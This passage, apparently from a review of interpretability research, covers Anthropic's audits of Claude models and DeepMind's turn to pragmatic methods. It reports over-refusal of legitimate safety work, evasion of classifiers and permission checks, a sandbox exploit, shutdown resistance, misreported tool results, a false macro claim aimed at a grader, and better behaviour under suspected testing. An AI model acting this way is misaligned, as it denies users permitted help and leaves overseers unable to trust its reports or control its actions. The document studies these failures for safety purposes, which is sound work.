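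This is probably the clearest case of an internal method changing the result of a Claude audit, because the test scores alone would have made the model look better than it was. The researchers needed a direction that affected the model's suspicion, but did not need to know how the model recognised tests or how suspicion led to better behaviour. The 8% is not an exact estimate of how the model behaves in real use, because the vector only partly removed the suspicion and changing activations can alter behaviour for unrelated reasons.

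Anthropic checked for such side effects in Claude Opus 4.6 by steering with random vectors, which came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. The steering strength was about a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, roughly the highest that didn't produce strange output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that one of the four evaluation-awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other three and the random vectors had much smaller effects.

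The successful vector contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having an ordinary conversation. Subtracting it mainly made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more cooperative with misuse in real use than in tests, or checking for signs of a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would also run this check with real users. A faithful circuit could help decide between these explanations by showing whether the signal for a test feeds into the signal for a harmful request.

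In April 2026, auditors also used steering to suppress the same kind of awareness in the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. This increased its deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic considered the result moderately concerning but released the model.

### An attribution graph for a misreported result

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also includes a well-documented use of a circuit. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one example, a user asked it to run code whose correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491.

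The first internal evidence looked bad, because features related to bugs and deception were active. Anthropic therefore investigated whether the model was deliberately deceiving the user. Its researchers computed an attribution graph for the answer, using a method that also traces attention, and found two competing pathways:

1. While reading the question, the model had already worked out the answer, and an "ends in 91" feature represented it.
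2. After the tool ran, an "ends in 92" feature represented the tool's result.
3. When writing its reply, the model attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier answer.

The model therefore seems to have given the wrong report because it relied on the earlier calculation, without any plan to deceive. A developer would address that cause directly by training the model to copy tool results accurately, and might miss it by training against dishonesty.

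The researchers compared the graph with two other kinds of evidence. An activation oracle found references to deception only from the point where the model gave the answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Both results suggest the model detected the discrepancy only after writing the number. Its behaviour was still misleading, and by then the model apparently represented it as misleading.

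These checks are better evidence for the timing of the deception signal than for the graph. A direct test of the graph would suppress the "ends in 91" feature at the question and check whether the model then reports 492. Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic does not report such an experiment in its account of this case, or how much of the computation the graph left unexplained.

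In other parts of the same audit, simpler tools were enough. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia was already active on the word "next", well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. These results led them to suspect that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They found such examples in the data.

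Claude models also refused some legitimate requests to help with safety research. Opus 4.6 refused 14%, and the Claude 4.5 models around 60%. In one case Opus 4.6 refused to help make tests more realistic, arguing that this would undermine safety evaluations. The argument made so little sense that the auditors suspected a cover story. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the prompt, and no new features for concealment became active when it gave its reasons. This suggests that the model misread the request as harmful and was not being deliberately deceptive. The internal evidence also pointed to a mistake in the case of the tool result, but there it included a graph.

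### Turning activations into text

The activation oracles in the Opus 4.6 audit were an early use of what Anthropic published in May 2026 as natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

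1. Run the original model on some text and save its activation h at one token and one layer.
2. Have the verbalizer write a description z of that activation.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which produces its best guess, ĥ.
4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Train the reconstructor to make the error smaller, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

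The idea is that a description can't lead to a good reconstruction unless it contains much of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

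This score doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs, the text sometimes became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French before reconstruction. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

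Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. The steering succeeded only about half the time, often making the model end the line with "mouse" or "house".

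An NLA describes what the model represents at one point. It does not find circuits, so it can't show how the model computed that representation or what later layers do with it. For the misreported tool result, the NLA's description suggested that the model had gone back to an answer it worked out earlier, and the attribution graph then traced the pathways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and slower methods to test them.

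### Evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention

The auditors mainly used NLAs to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe each one, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1%.

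Each response has 50 descriptions that could be flagged. If one description in 1,000 were wrongly flagged and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would have at least one false flag. Real transcripts from Anthropic's own programmers went through the same procedure, so they are an important comparison. In those transcripts, 2 of 50 responses were flagged, both in conversations about designing evaluations.

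Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers tried to change its suspicion and checked whether the measurement changed too. The measurement rose when they added a steering vector for evaluation awareness and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to be more realistic, it stayed the same or fell in every set. This is good evidence that the measurement tracks suspicion, but 26% is still not an estimate of how often the model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion in more responses than the NLA flagged, because 50 tokens often missed the passage containing the mention.

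Direct questioning had also suggested that the model recognised tests more often than it said so. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions. When the institute asked about a single test conversation, the model recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time. Asking may make a model think of something it had not considered, and a deceptive model could lie, so questioning doesn't measure quite the same thing as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. But questioning is much easier, and they did not compare their results with it or with a probe.

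During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, auditors applied an NLA to a training transcript in which the model was told not to use macros in a piece of code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. Anyone who read the code could have found the false statement, but the descriptions suggested a motive for it.

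### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used NLAs in the auditing game with the hidden goal. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had trained on the invented research.

Without access to the model's training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the response, and found that they labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models. The SAE showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

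An auditor that fails more than 85% of the time can't be used to clear a model. The result also depended on choices that a real auditor would have to make without knowing the answer. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found features for the biases. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual habits but never the idea behind them. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

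### Invented details and the cost of reading

NLA descriptions are often wrong about details. For the rhyme about the carrot, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. For a text on Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Readers can easily catch such errors by checking the prompt, but a false statement about what the model is thinking is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

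The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training improved the reconstruction score. A description can produce a good reconstruction because its general theme is right, even if several of its sentences are false. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Similarly, a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if parts of it are wrong.

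The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might also infer something that the activation does not contain. Sparse autoencoders and probes are simpler and less able to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and look for confirmation from other methods.

NLAs may take less compute to train than the dictionaries behind attribution graphs. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, not counting the preparatory training. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 3,844 GPU-hours for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of that size. But the transcoder covers every layer and shows connections, while the NLA covers only one layer. Reading activations with an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the NLA generates about 500 tokens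 for each one. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to read.

### Audits in late 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this reading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a Claude-based investigator that uses an NLA to search transcripts for places where the model's internal state seems to differ from what it wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. The section on internal analysis relies on NLAs and describes no attribution graphs.

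In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no way to run code in that conversation, so the claim was false. According to the NLA's descriptions of those words, the model had never run the experiment and was inventing the story. If those descriptions are accurate, the model knew its claim was false, which the transcript alone does not show. The investigator also found cases where the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it.

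Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment and that earlier models had shown similar ones. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so its findings don't show how common the patterns are. The findings also come from an early version of the model.

The same system card describes several incidents discovered from the model's actions. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. An outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

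## Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned from full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind and Anthropic carried out much of the research described so far, but neither company's interpretability team still treats full reverse-engineering as its main goal. DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's on 3 December 2026. DeepMind's team changed course because reverse-engineering had achieved less than they hoped, while Anthropic's team points to pressing safety problems in its newest models. Both teams still work with models' activations.

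### Slow progress at Google DeepMind

According to Wiblin, by July 2025 Nanda had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to seeing it as a "high chance of medium big deal". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the later decision to turn from full reverse-engineering.

Some of the obstacles it lists concern the tools. Dictionaries such as SAEs leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and the team sees no sign that this error will go away. Larger dictionaries reveal new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so the error includes real information about the model. Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable might avoid some of these problems, but the team doubts they will become cheap enough for frontier use.

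Other obstacles come from how people now use models. A reasoning model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for the next one. Gradients can't pass through the random sampling, so a method like attribution patching can explain one token but can't trace a decision through thousands of them. Agents add to the difficulty with tool calls and many rounds of conversation.

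The team also thinks that successful studies have explained only the most readable part of each network. It believes that some clear structure accounts for the main features of a model's behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also matters for performance. Researchers have made little progress on the tail, and the team is willing to ignore it or just limit its effects.

Its researchers now start from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then choose a task on today's models that measures progress toward it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering vectors and reading the model's reasoning. In one project, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the task was to leave the data unchanged but stop the model from learning the cue. After several ideas failed, the researchers succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's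 activations during training.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the vector that best suppressed the model's awareness of being tested came from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this.

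### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

DeepMind's doubts came partly from its own experiments. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and at first judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features. It then tested them on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results earlier in 2025.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage when the test data differed from the training data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features is less able to do so, and should keep working when those patterns disappear.

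The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a role, and still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that the probes had not seen.

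The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data at all. A probe on about 20 features did well on prompts like those in its training set but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

In another test, the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed. Another possible reason is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe combines many related ones.

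The SAEs did help the team clean its data. They showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Removing these differences slightly favoured the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same research, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones even in difficult conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that the earlier successes, including the gender classifier that Marks and colleagues repaired, each rest on one example, and that the comparisons vary in rigour.

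Unlearning gave similarly poor results. Smith and colleagues cite negative findings by Farrell and colleagues, whose set-up has since become a standard test for new SAEs. They saw more promise in unlearning for diffusion models, which mostly generate images. DeepMind also mentions a study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only text.

Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer. The team cut back its SAE research and kept SAEs as one tool among several.

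These experiments are only indirect evidence about faithful circuits because they tested features as detectors, which can work without showing how features affect one another. DeepMind still expects the lessons to apply to transcoders, which attribution graphs are built on, because it found that transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses.

### Judging explanations by results

DeepMind proposes judging reverse-engineering by its results on tasks rather than by its approximation error, and calls this its most controversial proposal. Nobody knows how low the error has to be. A perfect reconstruction would be excellent, but researchers don't expect one, and they can't tell from a drop in error from 20% to 15% what new things they can do.

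The apparent size of the error also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.5 when researchers insert an SAE, and to 10 when they replace the same activations with zeros. The SAE has recovered 7.5 of the 8.0 points lost by zeroing, or 94%. But if loss falls by 5% each time a developer doubles the training compute, getting from 2.5 back to 2.0 takes more than four doublings. By that measure, the model with the SAE is only as good as one trained with about a twentieth of the compute.

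Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was for an SAE at one layer, but a circuit of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers. Leo Gao agreed that percentages based on zero ablation look misleadingly high. The faithfulness score for circuits has the same form, so a circuit that scores 0.94 could also have lost much of the model's ability.

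Under DeepMind's proposal, raising a circuit's faithfulness from 0.85 to 0.95 is progress only if it helps someone do a task better, such as predicting a failure or making an edit that lasts. The pruning test by Seth and colleagues gives some support for this standard, because higher patching scores tended to go with worse results.

The task can be a test of understanding rather than a safety application. Researchers might look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model acting deceptively, or write inputs that should cause the model to make mistakes if their explanation is right. If a single direction in the activations controls refusal, for example, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model does well by this standard, because researchers used it to predict mistakes on long nested lists that the full model then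 made.

DeepMind also asks for results that don't depend on interpretability concepts. It prefers evidence that a steering vector increases how often a model blackmails someone over evidence that an SAE feature has a causal effect and a plausible label.

Results on tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set but still miss strategic deception. DeepMind also shares Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' worry that some wins in the auditing game were little more than an elaborate text search.

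An explanation can also succeed on a task and still be wrong. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes how the editing method ROME made a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the stored fact. But if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a signal strong enough to override the old fact without removing it. A developer who had tested only the directions would have wrongly concluded that the fact had been replaced. A faithful account of the mechanism could have revealed the problem before anyone thought to ask about Obama.

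### Anthropic's newer priorities

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's former agenda was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Circuit research was central to that agenda. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

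Anthropic turned from full reverse-engineering partly because it now has real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what happened inside the model when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to the decision, and explain it to the public. Anthropic's team has put considerable effort into such cases, including an incident during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

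Another reason is that models' written reasoning may become a poorer guide to their behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants better monitors that read activations directly. It also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

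A year earlier, DeepMind's team had found black-box methods, such as reading a model's reasoning, surprisingly powerful, and no longer believed that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous. Lindsey, by contrast, expects black-box methods to weaken. Neither position requires full reverse-engineering, because monitors and incident investigations can work with a partial account of the network.

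Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, some of it at a coarser level than circuits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models keep a small set of concepts available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. They find these concepts with the J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version of the lens, which clusters activations and discards most of the clusters that give poor readings. The lens shows which concepts a model represents at a given layer, but a circuit would also have to show how the model computed them.

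Research on features and their connections continued during this period. In May 2026, Anthropic was still using the connections between features to choose which features to steer, and its June update included a new kind of SAE. The attribution graph in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 fits the new priorities, since it helped explain one specific misbehaviour.

### The argument for full understanding

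Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the original goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's argument that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure also undermines comparisons of methods by their performance on tasks. A model might behave well until it has a real opportunity to act against its developers, and every comparison would take place before then. A probe and a complete circuit might do equally well on all of them, but only the circuit would include the condition that changes the model's behaviour. That condition could also lie in the messy remainder that DeepMind is willing to leave unexplained.

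DeepMind's team replies that interpretability can make a difference without complete understanding, and that reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. This doesn't answer Gao's point about untested situations. The stronger reply is that there may not be enough time. According to Wiblin, Nanda sees no way to reach deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. If he is right, complete circuits won't be available by then, and the choice is between partial methods.

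Critics also argue that short-term comparisons discourage work aimed at understanding models. A team that traces a circuit may have to train dictionaries and patch thousands of components, and others will compare its result with that of a probe that takes almost no effort. If researchers continue only the projects that win such comparisons, they will drop work that taught them something about the model but didn't improve a metric. One reader of Google DeepMind's post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, so a preference for work that produces useful results within ten years might have excluded both.

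DeepMind's team accepts part of this. Its members agree that some undirected research should continue, but disagree about how much the field needs. They think researchers already do too much because they enjoy it. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether an idea shows signs of working, or later for slow work such as designing new architectures.

The team's main example fits this advice less well than it first appears. According to Google DeepMind, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with curiosity about what the model would do if it thought it was in real use. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but revealed no blackmail. A team that had aimed only to reduce the mentions could have stopped there. Another project supervised by Lindsey, on what makes a model act as an assistant, ran for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a direction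 they could test against jailbreaks. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight, but not much help in reaching it. DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good research judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

Another objection is that simple methods may fail on models that conceal more. DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance relied on reasons that the model had written down. In a follow-up by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told that it took priority. DeepMind couldn't investigate because the models are closed. Steering vectors have a different weakness. Researchers have to choose the concept for the pair of prompts, so they won't write prompts for a goal they don't suspect.

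This is a good argument for looking inside models, but a weaker one for full circuits. If models' reasoning becomes less informative, Anthropic plans to monitor activations, and partial understanding may be enough for that. The evidence that internal tools work better against concealment is also mixed. They helped in Shone and Dunlap's audits but not on the *AuditBench* models with the strongest training against confessing, and neither study tested circuits.

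### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI and Goodfire have kept more of the original programme. OpenAI published its weight-sparse models shortly before DeepMind's announcement. The project aims only for a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, so it isn't defeated by DeepMind's objection that such models need too much compute for frontier use. But OpenAI still has to show that understanding such a model helps people understand a frontier model.

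Cammarata, at Goodfire, suggests that the field made a mistake when it moved from studying a network's own neurons to training a second model, called a dictionary, to extract features. If neurons are interpretable after all, the approximation error that discouraged DeepMind is a problem with dictionaries, and researchers can go back to studying the network itself. Cammarata expects AI agents to run many of the experiments, and Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write descriptions of neurons.

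Goodfire's published tests mostly measure how well those descriptions predict a neuron's activity, and how little the model's performance drops when weak activations are set to zero. By DeepMind's standard, these tests score the explanation rather than performance on a task. Shone and Dunlap's audits come closer to that standard because auditors were more successful with neuron readings, but they did not use a circuit connecting the neurons. A circuit of perfectly readable neurons would still face two of the other obstacles DeepMind identified, self-repair and the random choice of each token in a long chain of reasoning.
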